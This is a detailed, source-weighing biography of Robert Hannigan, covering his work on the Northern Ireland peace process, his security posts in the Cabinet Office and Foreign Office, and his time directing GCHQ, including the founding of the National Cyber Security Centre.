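# Robert Hannigan: from the Northern Ireland peace process to GCHQ, BlueVoyant and Oxford

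## Oxford and the Northern Ireland peace process, to 2007

Robert Hannigan (born 1965) is a former British civil servant who worked on the Northern Ireland peace process under Tony Blair, advised the prime minister on security, and directed the intelligence agency GCHQ from 2014 to 2017. He then moved into the cyber security business, and in 2021 he became Warden (head) of Wadham College, Oxford, where he had been a student.

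British civil servants are permanent officials who stay in post when the government changes. They owe the same service to ministers of any party and carry out policy for which the ministers answer to Parliament. Ministers also bring in political appointees, who leave when they do. Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff and chief negotiator on Northern Ireland, was a political appointee. Hannigan was the permanent official who worked beside him in the last years of the talks.

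Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) intercepts communications and protects the government's own information. According to Civil Service World's *GCHQ director Robert Hannigan steps down after two years in post* (2017), its director is in effect its permanent secretary, a department's most senior official. Its sister agencies are MI5, formally the Security Service, which works against terrorism and espionage inside the United Kingdom, and MI6, formally the Secret Intelligence Service, which gathers intelligence abroad. The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), made up of MPs and peers, oversees the policies, spending, administration and operations of all three.

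### Education and work before 2000

Hannigan was born in Gloucestershire, not far from GCHQ, and grew up in Yorkshire. He entered Wadham in 1983 to read classics, according to the University of Oxford's *Robert Hannigan nominated as next Warden of Wadham College*, and then studied at Heythrop College, a University of London college that specialised in philosophy and theology. Accounts of what he was preparing for differ, though both may be true. The student newspaper The Oxford Blue reported in 2021 that The Tablet, a Catholic weekly, had described him as having trained for the priesthood at a London seminary. The Irish Post's *The Irish outsider set to lead British intelligence agency GCHQ* (2014) reports that he trained as a teacher and "possibly" considered the priesthood.

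He then worked in the private sector, but no source names his employers. The UK government's *Appointment of the new Director of GCHQ* (2014) says only that he joined the civil service from there, without giving the industry or dates, and the career list on the *About* page of his website starts in 2007. The public record is nearly blank from about 1987, when he would have finished his four-year Oxford classics degree, to 2000.

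### From the press office to the talks

In 2000 Hannigan joined the Northern Ireland Office, the government department that ran London's side of the political talks, as deputy director of communications. He became director of communications the following year, as Simpson reported in *GCHQ head worked for NIO* (2014). In 2004 he became associate political director, and in 2005 he succeeded Jonathan Phillips as director-general (political). The official biography goes straight from director of communications to "principal adviser" to Blair and successive Northern Ireland secretaries, responsible for negotiating with the parties "and other groups" and for liaison with the Irish government and the US administration. The *Northern Ireland Peace Process* page of Robert Hannigan's website identifies the other groups as the armed paramilitaries.

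Before he became a negotiator, Hannigan had spent four years as a press officer working out how each community would hear a government statement, which taught him much of what he needed for the new job. In *Peacemaking in Northern Ireland*, a speech he gave as Northern Ireland secretary, Hain (2007) explained how ministers judged whether a party leader was sincere and how far that leader could carry his supporters. They drew on "political intelligence" that Northern Ireland Office civil servants had gathered in local communities over many years, on dealings with the media, and on opinion polls. For parties tied to paramilitary groups, they also had counter-terrorist intelligence assessments. Hain described monitoring and influencing public opinion as a key part of the process at every point.

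A released Irish state paper, reported by the news site The Journal, gives some idea of the job that Hannigan took over. It is a note of a meeting between British and Irish officials at Downing Street on 19 March 2004. Powell, reflecting Blair's impatience, wanted to set republicans a summer deadline for ending paramilitary activity. If they missed it, London would try to form a government without them. Phillips doubted that unionists would be ready to reciprocate before that June's European elections, and his department thought autumn more realistic. He also said he would use his contacts to discourage an independent monitoring body from naming the leaders of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The political director's job thus included advising on timing and passing on private messages, and he was free to disagree with Downing Street. Phillips still held the senior post at the time, and The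 Journal's account does not mention Hannigan.

Hannigan's own publicity is imprecise about how long he did this work. His website says he lived in Belfast "for nearly ten years" and worked on the peace process as Blair's principal civil service adviser. But he entered the civil service in 2000 and left for the Cabinet Office in 2007, and he held the top political post for only about two of those seven years. He could have lived in Belfast before 2000, in his undocumented private-sector years, but he could not have been Blair's civil service adviser then. The Irish Times' *Former key Belfast adviser appointed to top job in British surveillance agency* (2014) goes further and says he was based there "throughout the peace process", although the central agreement of that process dates from 1998. Wadham College's *Robert Hannigan* more safely says that he worked on the process "for many years".

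### The deadlock

Northern Ireland's unionists want to remain in the United Kingdom, and its nationalists want to join the Republic of Ireland. After three decades of violence, the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 set up power-sharing, under which parties from both sides would govern together. The arrangement broke down over weapons. David Trimble, the Ulster Unionist leader, resigned as first minister in July 2001, blaming the IRA, which had fought British rule, for refusing to begin disarming. The IRA made a start that October. *The State Department's Northern Ireland Special Envoys*, a scholarly essay on the American role, attributes this largely to pressure from Washington after the attacks of 11 September and the arrest of three suspected IRA men in Colombia, though it concedes that the IRA had already been preparing to disarm. Distrust persisted, and in October 2002 London suspended the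 devolved government and ran Northern Ireland directly.

In the November 2003 election, the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), led by the Reverend Ian Paisley, overtook Trimble's party. The DUP had opposed the 1998 agreement and refused to govern with Sinn Féin, the republican party linked to the IRA. Downing Street and the Northern Ireland Office had feared this result because they expected it to bring a political "ice age" of five to ten years.

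In 2005 the IRA formally ended its campaign and put its weapons out of use. That met the main unionist demand of the previous decade, but the DUP also wanted Sinn Féin to support the police, whom republicans had long treated as an arm of the British state. Sinn Féin did not want to do so and then find that the DUP still would not share power. Each leadership could plausibly tell its supporters that the other should act first.

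Hain, who became Northern Ireland secretary in May 2005, decided to use deadlines to force the parties to agree. If they failed, Assembly members would lose their salaries, their parties would lose public funding, and voters would face unpopular measures from London, above all new water charges. He accepted that the whole process might collapse as a result.

### From St Andrews to 8 May 2007

In October 2006 the British and Irish governments held three days of talks with the parties at a hotel in St Andrews, Scotland. The agreement the governments published on 13 October required support for the police and the rule of law, and a commitment by every party to share power. 4NI's *St Andrews pivotal moment states Hain* quotes the secretary of state calling the two requirements foundations that "stand together or fall together". The deadline for restoring devolution moved from 24 November 2006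 to 26 March 2007. agendaNi's *St Andrews Agreement* records that missing the new deadline would mean the immediate dissolution of the Assembly and new partnership arrangements between London and Dublin.

The original date, 24 November, still mattered because the Assembly met that day to name its future leaders. Sinn Féin nominated Martin McGuinness as deputy first minister. Paisley, who faced a revolt in his own party, gave only a conditional promise to serve as first minister. DUP hardliners planned to weaken that promise further by raising points of order, but the sitting broke up before they could, when Michael Stone, a loyalist killer, tried to force his way into the building. In *How olive branch made of walnut and some bad art*, a reconstruction published in The Irish Times on 8 May 2007, Gerry Moriarty considered Stone an unlikely saviour of the agreement.

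Blair spent his Christmas holiday in Florida on the telephone to Paisley and Gerry Adams, the president of Sinn Féin, taking two or three dozen long calls by one source's estimate. In a statement on New Year's Day, Paisley promised that his party would "not be found wanting" once republicans supported the police. This angered Adams, who believed Paisley had promised Blair something firmer, but Adams and his colleagues still persuaded a special party conference to back the police. In the Assembly election of March 2007, the DUP and Sinn Féin both gained at the expense of their moderate rivals.

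The British timetable ran into trouble in the last week. Frank Millar reports in *How the deal was won*, written for The Irish Times within days of the events, that officials had been confident Paisley would take office on Monday 26 March. On Wednesday 21 March, Paisley's deputy, Peter Robinson, told Blair that keeping to the date would damage the DUP. Blair accepted on the Friday that Paisley would not meet the deadline, but he would not postpone it for the DUP's sake alone. The party would have to win Sinn Féin's consent to a later date, which left the decision with Adams.

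On Saturday 24 March the DUP's executive voted, with about 90 per cent in favour, to enter government with Sinn Féin on 8 May. Robinson then led a team to Stormont Castle, Hain's official base outside Belfast, to persuade McGuinness and his colleagues that the new date was genuine. They talked from six in the evening until midnight without shaking hands. On Sunday the two sides exchanged drafts of the statements their leaders would read, and on Monday 26 March Paisley and Adams sat down together in public for the first time and announced the deal. Hain had always said the deadline could not change, but the next day he took emergency legislation through the Commons to postpone it. Paisley and McGuinness took office on 8 May.

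### What Blair, Powell and Seldon credit to Hannigan

None of these Irish Times reports from 2007 names Hannigan. Officials usually go unnamed in such stories, so his absence is little evidence for or against his involvement. Public accounts of his role come from people close to Blair or from writers who interviewed them.

In his memoir, *A Journey* (2010), Blair presents Hannigan, "a great young official", as an example of creative thinking. By then, Blair writes, Hannigan was Downing Street's chief official for Northern Ireland. Hannigan's website carries a stronger tribute, attributed to Blair without a source: "Robert was absolutely pivotal to getting the job done." The Oxford Blue placed the line in Blair's "biography", probably because the website puts it next to a claim that Hannigan is the only official the autobiography singles out. Blair may well have supplied the words as a personal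 endorsement, but they should not be treated as a quotation from *A Journey*.

Powell's *Great Hatred, Little Room* (2008) is more useful, because Powell was present at much of what he describes and published only a year later. He places Hannigan at private crisis meetings with Adams and McGuinness, and credits him with a key role in brokering agreement with Paisley and the DUP during and after St Andrews. The passages that biographical accounts cite on Hannigan all fall between pages 272 and 305 of the 338-page book. Like the dates of his posts, this suggests that he mattered most in the closing phase, after others had negotiated the 1998 agreement. Powell was also a close colleague, so he had good reason to be generous.

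The other book that accounts of Hannigan's role rely on is Anthony Seldon's *Blair Unbound* (2007), a biography of the prime minister's later years. They use it for the meetings with republicans and the events of March 2007.

Accounts of the peace process also call other people "pivotal". *The State Department's Northern Ireland Special Envoys* uses the word for the American diplomats Richard Haass and Mitchell Reiss, but notes that other scholars doubt that outsiders made much difference. The Critic's *Back door diplomacy* uses it for three MI5 and MI6 officers who helped to draw the IRA towards politics. Hannigan's claim to the word is narrower and better founded than the quotation on his website suggests, since he was the senior official dealing with the DUP and Sinn Féin when they reached agreement.

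### The diamond-shaped table

The best-known story about Hannigan concerns how Paisley and Adams were seated for the photograph of 26 March. Both parties knew that the photograph would matter at least as much as the statements. The DUP wanted the two men to face each other as adversaries, while Sinn Féin wanted them side by side as partners. Andrew Rawnsley's *The End of the Party*, as quoted in The Irish Post, credits the solution to the "ingenuity of Robert Hannigan", who proposed a diamond-shaped table with both men at its apex.

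Moriarty's 2007 account describes the same dispute and much the same solution, but does not name the person who suggested it. The two delegations would sit along adjoining sides of a square table and meet at the corner. The DUP agreed, provided that each leader sat in the middle of his own team. Sinn Féin rejected that condition and insisted that Paisley and Adams sit on either side of the corner, as they did in the photograph. Millar mentions only a "protracted discussion" between the parties about the table's size and shape.

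None of this contradicts Rawnsley. Moriarty does not say whose idea it was, and a British official could have put it forward even if he was not in the room, since the parties were meeting on government premises and had separate rooms to retire to. The Irish Times' *Basis of deal agreed on Sunday*, its report of the Monday meeting, adds that Robinson and McGuinness spent Sunday evening in neighbouring offices and communicated through "senior officials". It is unclear whose officials these were, and according to Millar, party officials did most of Sunday's work. Hannigan probably did propose the shape, but the placing of the two leaders elbow to elbow at the corner, which made the picture striking, came from Sinn Féin's bargaining.

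A second claim, made in biographical accounts that draw on Seldon, is that Hannigan chaired the first meeting between the DUP and Sinn Féin. This is harder to accept because Millar is emphatic that the two parties negotiated on their own on the Saturday, with no ministers or government officials present. He lists the five people on each side.

Part of the difficulty is that "first" can refer to different meetings. Members of the two parties had already questioned each other across a table in a committee of the previous Assembly, but the Saturday session at Stormont Castle was their first direct negotiation. The meeting on Monday 26 March, at Parliament Buildings nearby, was the first between Paisley and Adams, and the parties needed the table for that one. The Irish Times describes private talks between the delegations that morning, followed by the two statements, and mentions no chairman.

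If the claim refers to the Saturday, it conflicts with Millar's account, unless Hannigan opened the session and then withdrew. It could also refer to an earlier, undisclosed encounter. *The Long Good Friday*, the historian Paul Bew's review of Powell's book, noted that the book had infuriated the DUP by revealing back-channel contact with Sinn Féin from a time when the DUP denied any. Millar wrote within the week and was specific about who was there, so his account of the Saturday deserves more weight, and Hannigan's chairmanship remains unproven.

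Official papers may eventually settle the point. Ireland now typically releases its peace process records after twenty years, so the files for March 2007 should open at the end of 2027.

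## Security posts in the Cabinet Office and the Foreign Office, 2007 to 2014

Hannigan left Belfast in 2007, the year Gordon Brown succeeded Blair as prime minister, and took two jobs in London at once. As Prime Minister's Security Adviser, a new title, he advised Brown on terrorism, intelligence and security policy. He was also Head of Intelligence, Security and Resilience in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government. In that post he replaced Sir Richard Mottram, who was retiring.

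The intelligence scholar Davies explains in *Twilight of the Joint Intelligence Committee?* that Mottram's job had combined coordinating the intelligence agencies with responsibility for the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the body of senior officials that agrees intelligence assessments for ministers. The government now split these duties. Alex Allan became chairman of the JIC, while Hannigan took over coordinating the agencies and sat on the committee as a member.

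A single budget, the Single Intelligence Account, funds MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. Some biographical accounts describe Hannigan as its accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for the spending. Davies disagrees, saying that this duty went back to the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, while Hannigan kept the account's "day to day running". *About Robert Hannigan*, on his own site, describes him as responsible for the agencies' "funding and oversight", which is consistent with Davies as long as "oversight" does not mean command. The agencies' heads ran their own operations and answered to the home and foreign secretaries.

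The UK government says he oversaw the first National Security Strategy and regularly chaired COBR, the government's emergency committee, after terrorist incidents. He shared responsibility for counter-terrorism with a new office that Brown set up in the Home Office to coordinate it. Davies thought this office duplicated work the Cabinet Office was already doing.

Davies is even more critical of what happened in the summer of 2009. The Cabinet Office team managing the Single Intelligence Account, for which Hannigan was responsible, wrote a paper describing the budget as "the principal lever" for directing the agencies and proposing new committees to control it. Brown went further and moved the day-to-day direction of the agencies from the JIC to a new committee of officials. Davies argues that this separated the money from the priorities it was supposed to fund, and weakened both. He does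 not say whether Hannigan contributed to the paper or what Hannigan thought of the change.

### The child benefit discs

In October 2007 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), lost two discs holding the child benefit records of 25 million people. The discs disappeared after staff at its Child Benefit Office in Washington, in north-east England, sent them to the National Audit Office, which audits government spending. The records included names, addresses, dates of birth, National Insurance numbers and, for many families, bank details. The discs were password-protected but not encrypted.

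Kieran Poynter of PricewaterhouseCoopers investigated the loss at the government's request and called it "entirely avoidable", as ITPro reported in *Two reports slam HMRC for data breach*. The Independent Police Complaints Commission (2008) called HMRC's data handling "woefully inadequate" but did not blame individual staff.

On 21 November 2007 Brown announced a wider review of how every department stored and used data. He gave the task to the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Gus O'Donnell, who chaired the 13-member steering group and signed the foreword to the resulting report, the Cabinet Office's *Data Handling Procedures in Government* (2008). Hannigan was a member of the group. The report credits no individual author, although it is sometimes called the Hannigan Report. Hannigan's staff may well have done much of the work, which would explain the nickname. The group left the inquiry into the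 lost discs to Poynter, although some accounts say Hannigan led it.

The reviewers concluded that departments should remain responsible for their own data, because they understood it best, but needed common minimum rules, named people to apply them and more outside checks. Much of the existing guidance was classified, so outsiders could not judge whether it was any good.

They also had to decide which data to protect. The legal category of "personal data" was too broad for a single technical standard, and "sensitive personal data" was too narrow. The Cabinet Office therefore defined an intermediate category, "protected personal information". It covered anything that linked an identifiable person to information whose release could cause significant harm or distress. It also covered any unpublished set of records on 1,000 or more people, whatever they contained.

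The child benefit file was 25,000 times that threshold. Under the new rules, HMRC would preferably have let the auditors consult the records on its own secure system or through a secure remote connection. If the data had to move, HMRC should have sent it electronically over a secure channel. It could have used a disc only as a last resort, and the disc would have had to be encrypted and hold only the minimum the auditors needed. A senior manager known as the information asset owner, whose job was to know what the file contained and who could see it, would have had to approve the transfer.

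Other rules dealt with habits and accountability. Departments had to:

- assess the risks to their information every quarter, and put a board member in charge of them;
- train everyone with access to protected data on appointment and then once a year;
- limit and log access to electronic records;
- hire independent experts to test their defences if they handled records on 100,000 people or more;
- assess the effect on privacy before building new systems;
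- publish a summary of data losses in their annual reports.

Failure to apply the controls could count as gross misconduct, but the Cabinet Office was wary of applying this too strictly, since frightened staff might hide mistakes or refuse to share data. It also allowed some exceptions to encryption, such as back-up tapes that staff might need immediately. It could not simply impose the rules on local councils and other independent public bodies. Sir David Omand, a former GCHQ director who had previously held the coordinating job, was by then examining a separate incident involving highly classified documents.

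### The first Cyber Security Strategy

Brown had also asked officials in 2007 to assess the scale of the threat from attacks over the internet. Their work led to the United Kingdom's first Cyber Security Strategy, published in 2009. The UK government later called Hannigan "responsible for" the strategy. The Associated Press made the stronger claim, in *Diplomat who has advised on counterterrorism appointed to head UK's GCHQ*, that he had "developed" it.

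Hannigan himself is more critical of the strategy. In *Organising a Government for Cyber*, a paper for the defence think tank RUSI, Hannigan (2019) calls it "more of a scoping document than a useable strategy". He credits Brown with commissioning it and does not claim to have written it. Describing him as "responsible for" it is probably fair, since he was the senior Cabinet Office official for security at the time, but the phrase refers to his oversight and does not establish who drafted it.

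The strategy did identify two lasting problems: a shortage of skills and a lack of central control. According to Hannigan, some 15 departments, agencies and police bodies believed they had a key role in cyber security. Few of those giving advice had deep technical knowledge, and it was unclear who should handle large incidents.

The government set up two bodies in response. The Office for Cyber Security, in the Cabinet Office, made policy with a small staff, mostly on loan from elsewhere. The Cyber Security Operations Centre, at GCHQ's headquarters in Cheltenham, was to monitor developments online, analyse trends and improve the technical response to incidents. It drew on CESG, the arm of GCHQ that advised government on protecting its information. CESG had most of the expertise but limited powers, and many GCHQ staff regarded a posting there as a step down. Hannigan credits two successive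 directors of GCHQ, David Pepper and Iain Lobban, with starting to change that.

The new bodies left responsibility divided among the same departments. Hannigan calls them a "tentative first step". The government addressed the problem again in 2016, when it created the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

### The Foreign Office and the cyber programme

Hannigan became director-general for defence and intelligence at the Foreign Office on 29 March 2010, less than six weeks before the election that brought David Cameron's coalition to power. Cameron created a National Security Council and the post of National Security Adviser, which combined Hannigan's old advisory role with foreign and defence policy.

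In his new post Hannigan was the lead adviser on counter-proliferation (stopping the spread of nuclear and other weapons) and on other defence matters. He also advised the foreign secretary, William Hague, on intelligence policy and operations, according to a biography published by the Federalist Society, an American legal organisation. The intelligence advice mattered because the foreign secretary is closely involved in directing MI6 and GCHQ, whose work overseas carries diplomatic risks. Hague told the ISC that during the Libyan conflict of 2011, GCHQ's reports on Libya alone could fill a ministerial red box in a day. How much of this Hannigan handled is not public. While in this post he gave the character reference that led to his resignation from GCHQ in 2017.

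Hannigan's account of the coalition's cyber policy is the fullest available. Cameron decided that a cabinet committee should oversee the subject and chose Hague to chair it, because Hague had the seniority to make other ministers cooperate. Hannigan thinks a junior minister with "cyber" in the title would not have had that leverage. Hague wrote to Cameron and the cabinet setting the aim of making Britain "the safest place to live and do business online". Hannigan is fairly careful about credit, and comes nearest to claiming a share of it when he writes that "we" debated the wording at length.

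The government aimed to make Britain a harder target than other countries, so that criminals would go elsewhere and good security would attract investors. Hannigan admits that this may sound cynical, and says the government expected other countries to improve their own defences in turn. He concedes that the theory will stay untested for some time, because cyber security is so hard to measure.

The 2010 defence review set aside £650 million for a National Cyber Security Programme at a time of severe spending cuts. Nearly 60 per cent of the money went to GCHQ. The committee Hague chaired supervised the programme, and the Cabinet Office's cyber unit managed it under a second strategy, published in 2011. Hannigan had left the Cabinet Office by then, so he did not run the programme, but he was advising Hague.

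In November 2011 Hague convened a conference on cyberspace in London, which included companies and civil society groups. Hannigan describes it as the first international governmental conference on the subject. Hague wanted to move towards something like arms control for the internet and proposed some norms of behaviour for states. Hannigan says Tim Dowse, a Foreign Office colleague, played a key role in drafting them. He also credits Lobban with *10 Steps to Cyber Security*, a 2012 guide that encouraged company boards to treat cyber attacks like any other business risk.

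In 2013 the government also started a partnership with industry to share information about threats, and a centre at GCHQ to assess those threats for ministers. It set up a national computer emergency response team in 2014. Hannigan acknowledges that some allies thought it did so "rather belatedly".

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee was less impressed at the time, complaining in its *Annual Report 2011–2012* (2012) that much of the work was "still at an early stage" twenty months into the programme. CESG had no long-term funding model, despite a recommendation the year before, and GCHQ was struggling to keep its internet specialists. Both problems remained when Hannigan became GCHQ's director.

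Hague later called him "a wise adviser on many security issues" in a foreword to Hannigan's own paper. That is a friendly source, but "adviser" describes the job accurately. Ministers made the decisions and GCHQ did most of the technical work. The public evidence is not enough to separate Hannigan's contribution to the advice from his colleagues'.

### Chairing the Joint Intelligence Committee

RUSI's *Robert Hannigan CMG* and his own website both state that he chaired the JIC in 2011–12, but the government's 2014 announcement of his GCHQ appointment mentions only his long membership. The dates suggest that he filled in after Allan left the chair in late 2011. On 2 March 2012 the government named Jon Day, a senior Ministry of Defence official, as Allan's successor. Its announcement, *New chair for the Joint Intelligence Committee* (2012), mentions an internal competition and Allan's departure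 but no interim chair.

Hannigan was therefore most likely acting chairman for a few months while keeping his Foreign Office job, though no public document confirms the terms. The historian Lord Hennessy told the House of Lords on 12 December 2011 that a new chairman would be appointed early in the new year, but he did not mention a stand-in, according to Hansard's *Intelligence and Security Committee Annual Report for 2010-11 Debate* (2011). There was precedent for a Foreign Office chairman, since the department had supplied one from 1939 until the 1980s.

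If this reading is correct, he took the chair at an awkward time, just after a Cabinet Office review had told the JIC to take its agenda mainly from the National Security Council. From January 2012 the agency heads would attend only once a month, for the more important papers, and their subordinates would meet weekly to agree the rest. Hennessy feared that the committee would lose its independence from policymakers. Sir Peter Ricketts, the first National Security Adviser, thought it had become "rather too stately and formal" and needed to work faster. Hannigan complained in print years later that the JIC lacked the technical skill to assess cyber threats.

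### Appointment to GCHQ

Hague announced on 15 April 2014 that Hannigan would succeed Lobban that autumn. Sir Kim Darroch, who had followed Ricketts as National Security Adviser, had chaired the selection. Candidates had to be crown or civil servants but did not have to come from GCHQ.

GCHQ was under unusual scrutiny because Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had leaked details of GCHQ's surveillance the year before. Hague praised Hannigan's experience in "national security, counter-terrorism and international relations", and Darroch promised "energy, flair, deep knowledge". Neither mentioned technology or explained why they had passed over GCHQ's own staff.

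The Associated Press called Hannigan a diplomat, and The Irish Post's headline called him an "Irish outsider". He was working at the Foreign Office at the time but was not a career diplomat. His appointment had a precedent in Sir Francis Richards, who had also come from the Foreign Office, although the two directors since then, Pepper and Lobban, had risen through GCHQ. Hannigan had also dealt with the agency for seven years, first helping to run its budget and then advising the minister responsible for it.

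## Director of GCHQ and the founding of the National Cyber Security Centre, 2014 to 2017

Hannigan became director of GCHQ at the start of November 2014. Internet companies had grown wary of appearing to help intelligence agencies since Edward Snowden's leaks the year before.

### Technology companies and encryption

He criticised those companies in public almost at once, in a Financial Times article published on 4 November under the headline "The web is a terrorist's command-and-control network of choice". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Top UK spy*, his main example was the jihadist group Islamic State, which he thought more skilled at recruiting online than any earlier terrorist group. ITPro's *GCHQ boss says tech giants “in denial” over online terrorism threat* quotes him as writing that terrorists and criminals found the companies' services "as transformational as the rest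 of us". He wanted the companies to work more closely with the agencies, and argued that privacy was not an absolute right. RUSI's *Are Security Authorities Justified in Demanding More Cooperation from Internet Companies?* called the remarks controversial but not unprecedented.

techUK, the British technology industry's trade body, replied that companies should disclose data only within a clear legal framework. The Global Network Initiative, which campaigns on privacy and free expression online, was blunter. In a letter to the newspaper, reproduced in the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Responds to GCHQ in the Financial Times* (2014), its chair, Mark Stephens, complained that Hannigan had barely mentioned his own agency's mass surveillance. The need to intrude, the letter's headline ran, "must be demonstrated, not merely asserted".

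Hannigan returned to the subject in March 2016 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). By then the argument had narrowed to encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Many technologists feared that governments would demand "back doors", deliberate weaknesses that would let the authorities in but that criminals might also find. In *Front doors and strong locks*, Hannigan (2016) said he did not want to ban or weaken encryption and was not asking for mandatory back doors.

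He supported this with an example from GCHQ's own history. Until 1970, a sender and a receiver needed the same secret key, and delivering keys safely was expensive during the Cold War. That year James Ellis of GCHQ suggested that people might communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the idea secret, but academics outside government reached it independently. Almost everything people do online now depends on it. Hannigan published Ellis's two original papers on the day of the speech and conceded that GCHQ had not been "instinctively keen" to share.

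His second example was Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Alan Turing and his colleagues broke it without a back door, by exploiting flaws in its design and its operators' carelessness. Hannigan took this as evidence that the authorities could sometimes read encrypted messages without weakening encryption for everyone. But nobody had asked Enigma's makers to help, whereas governments wanted modern companies to hand over readable messages from their own services. A company can do that only if it keeps some way to read them.

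Hannigan explained that, under British law, a company served with a warrant should provide readable data where practicable. He answered "it depends" to the question of whether doing so would endanger other customers' data. He said he had no solutions to offer and proposed a forum where companies, academics and officials could look for them.

His tone had changed since 2014. He acknowledged that companies routinely helped within the law, regretted that readers had taken his article as an attack, and accepted that the agencies would sometimes be able to do nothing. He also said that elected politicians should set the limits and courts should enforce them, which was close to what techUK had asked for. He still wanted the companies to help the authorities access suspects' communications, and still thought most of the public would agree with him.

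Lawfare (2016), an American website on national security law, suggested that March 2016 might prove a turning point, because more people now accepted that system-wide back doors were a bad idea. Robert Hannigan's website says the speech "began a debate" that led to a workshop in 2018 and an essay by two GCHQ mathematicians on the principles for targeted access. The speech may have encouraged those discussions, but the debate was older, since in it he praised earlier reports on encryption from MIT and Harvard.

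### Why the government wanted a single centre

Hannigan also told the MIT audience that he answered to the prime minister for the nation's cyber security at least as much as for intelligence. The NCSC, the public-facing part of GCHQ, opened that October. The fullest account of its creation is Hannigan's 2019 RUSI paper.

George Osborne, the chancellor, had succeeded William Hague as chairman of the cabinet committee on cyber security. The overlapping bodies of 2009 had multiplied, and ministers could see how many there were from the attendance at meetings. Mark Carney, the governor of the Bank of England, was the most vocal critic. He visited GCHQ's London office and told Hannigan that financial companies were keen to work with the government but were getting advice from too many parts of it. He made the same complaint to Osborne, who was already inclined to merge the bodies.

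The existing policy had also stopped working. Since 2010 the government had mainly encouraged companies and individuals to protect themselves. Surveys showed that this had brought a significant improvement, which then levelled off. Hannigan concluded that any approach that relied on everyone doing the right thing "was bound to fail". He contrasted the internet, where too much of the work of staying safe still fell to the user, with the car industry, where regulation, insurance and competition had gradually made cars safer.

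Merging the advisory bodies would deal with Carney's complaint but do little about the plateau. To address the plateau, the government would have to block some attacks itself before they reached anyone.

### Choosing GCHQ

Officials first considered putting the existing teams in one building under a coordinator, as Australia did at the time. Many departments liked this idea because they would keep control of their own staff. Hannigan thought it might have improved coordination but fell well short of what ministers wanted.

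The alternative was to make the centre part of GCHQ, which had access to secret intelligence and most of the technical skill. The government had assumed that open bodies such as the computer emergency response team could handle most incidents and call in GCHQ for sophisticated attacks by foreign states. In practice, GCHQ was detecting and defending against a rising number of such attacks. David Cameron told Hannigan that many departments met after an incident, but most of the questions went to GCHQ. Foreign intelligence agencies would also find it easier to share secrets with GCHQ than with a new civil service body.

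Departments objected to losing control to a secret agency with an unusual culture. Some people worried that companies would not want to work with GCHQ so soon after the Snowden leaks. Hannigan says industry was "universally" in favour, but he cites no survey to support this.

He thought the resistance inside GCHQ was probably harder to overcome. Staff who had worked in secret would have to deal with the public, and they wondered how this would affect their careers. Even CESG was unsure whether it wanted responsibility for the whole country.

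Andrew Parker, the director general of MI5, gave up MI5's own cyber security advisers to the new centre, which made it harder for other departments to insist on keeping theirs. In Hannigan's account, Parker's role was decisive. The centre also absorbed CESG, the emergency response team and the unit that assessed cyber threats for ministers.

Osborne announced the plan at GCHQ in November 2015. The NCSC began work in October 2016 under Ciaran Martin, previously GCHQ's director general for cyber (Hill, 2016, *National Cyber Security Centre open for business*). Martin sat on GCHQ's board and reported to Hannigan. The centre handled around 600 incidents in its first year, more than its planners had expected, though the total depends on how serious an attack must be before the centre steps in. By early 2019 it had about 740 staff.

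Australia abandoned the looser model in July 2018 and put its centre wholly under its signals intelligence agency. This gives Hannigan's argument some support.

### What stayed outside

Most cyber attacks are crimes, so the NCSC could not work without police and prosecutors. But in Britain both are independent of ministers, so Hannigan and his colleagues thought it would be wrong to put them under the command of an intelligence agency. The National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime, therefore worked closely with the NCSC but kept its own chain of command.

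The planners also refused to make the centre a regulator. They believed a bank's regulator, for example, would understand banking better than GCHQ could. They also needed companies to report attacks promptly, and a company is less likely to admit a weakness to a body that can punish it. The NCSC advised regulators on what counted as reasonable security and left enforcement to them.

By 2019 Hannigan thought Britain had been "too slow to use regulatory levers" and had relied too much on exhortation. He pointed to cheap internet-connected cameras, which still work for their owners after criminals hijack them, so neither buyer nor maker has much reason to pay for better security.

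### Active Cyber Defence

While the government was still discussing the centre, Hannigan and Martin asked Ian Levy, a senior CESG expert, what he would do to make the whole country safer online if he could start afresh. Levy soon returned with 12 proposals, later refined to seven. These became Active Cyber Defence, a programme to block common attacks centrally instead of leaving each user to do it. When the ISC asked why nobody had thought of it before, Hannigan said that nobody had asked the right experts.

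One of the measures filters requests to the domain name system, the internet's address book. Computers find websites by number, so when an official clicks on a link, the computer first sends the site's name to a directory service to get the matching number. The NCSC and Nominet, the company that runs the register of .uk names, built a directory service for the public sector that checks each name against a list of sites known to be harmful. If the name is on the list, the service withholds the number and the computer cannot connect. This protects officials who do not notice that a link is dangerous, but the service cannot block a new malicious site until someone adds it to the list.

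In December 2017 the service was answering 1.23 billion requests a week. In a single week it blocked 273,329, or roughly one in 4,500. Only 5,768 of those were unique. In his published assessment, Levy found clear cases in which a government user would otherwise have reached a malicious site. The figures do not show how many of those visits would have done damage.

The evidence is better for another measure, in which a contractor looked for phishing sites (fake websites that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and asked the companies hosting them to take them down. The typical lifetime of a site posing as part of the British government fell from 42 hours to 10. Britain's share of the world's phishing sites fell from 5.5 to 2.9 per cent. But phishing worldwide grew by an estimated 50 per cent in the same year, so the number of sites in Britain probably fell by only about a fifth.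 This fits the government's aim of making Britain a harder target than other countries, but some of the criminals may have moved abroad.

Ministers were nervous about filtering the public's internet access because critics could compare it to China's system of censorship. Levy planned to explain the technology openly, have internet providers run it, and let anyone opt out. By early 2019 the government was filtering its own traffic but had not extended the service to citizens.

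### Who established the NCSC?

According to the author's note in the RUSI paper, Hannigan "established" the centre in 2016. The paper itself gives other people more credit. Osborne chaired the committee, wanted fewer bodies and had the authority to overrule departments. Parker gave up staff when others were reluctant to. Martin, who had already reformed CESG, built and ran the new organisation, and Levy devised its most original programme.

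Hannigan still played a considerable part. As director he had to persuade a secretive agency to accept a public role, and he was ultimately responsible for the result. He writes that "we" put the idea of a national centre to Osborne's committee, without saying who first thought of it. Hague writes in his foreword that Hannigan came "to oversee the establishment" of the centre, which is the more accurate description. Hannigan is the source for most of the detail about who persuaded whom, and Osborne, Martin and Parker might remember it differently.

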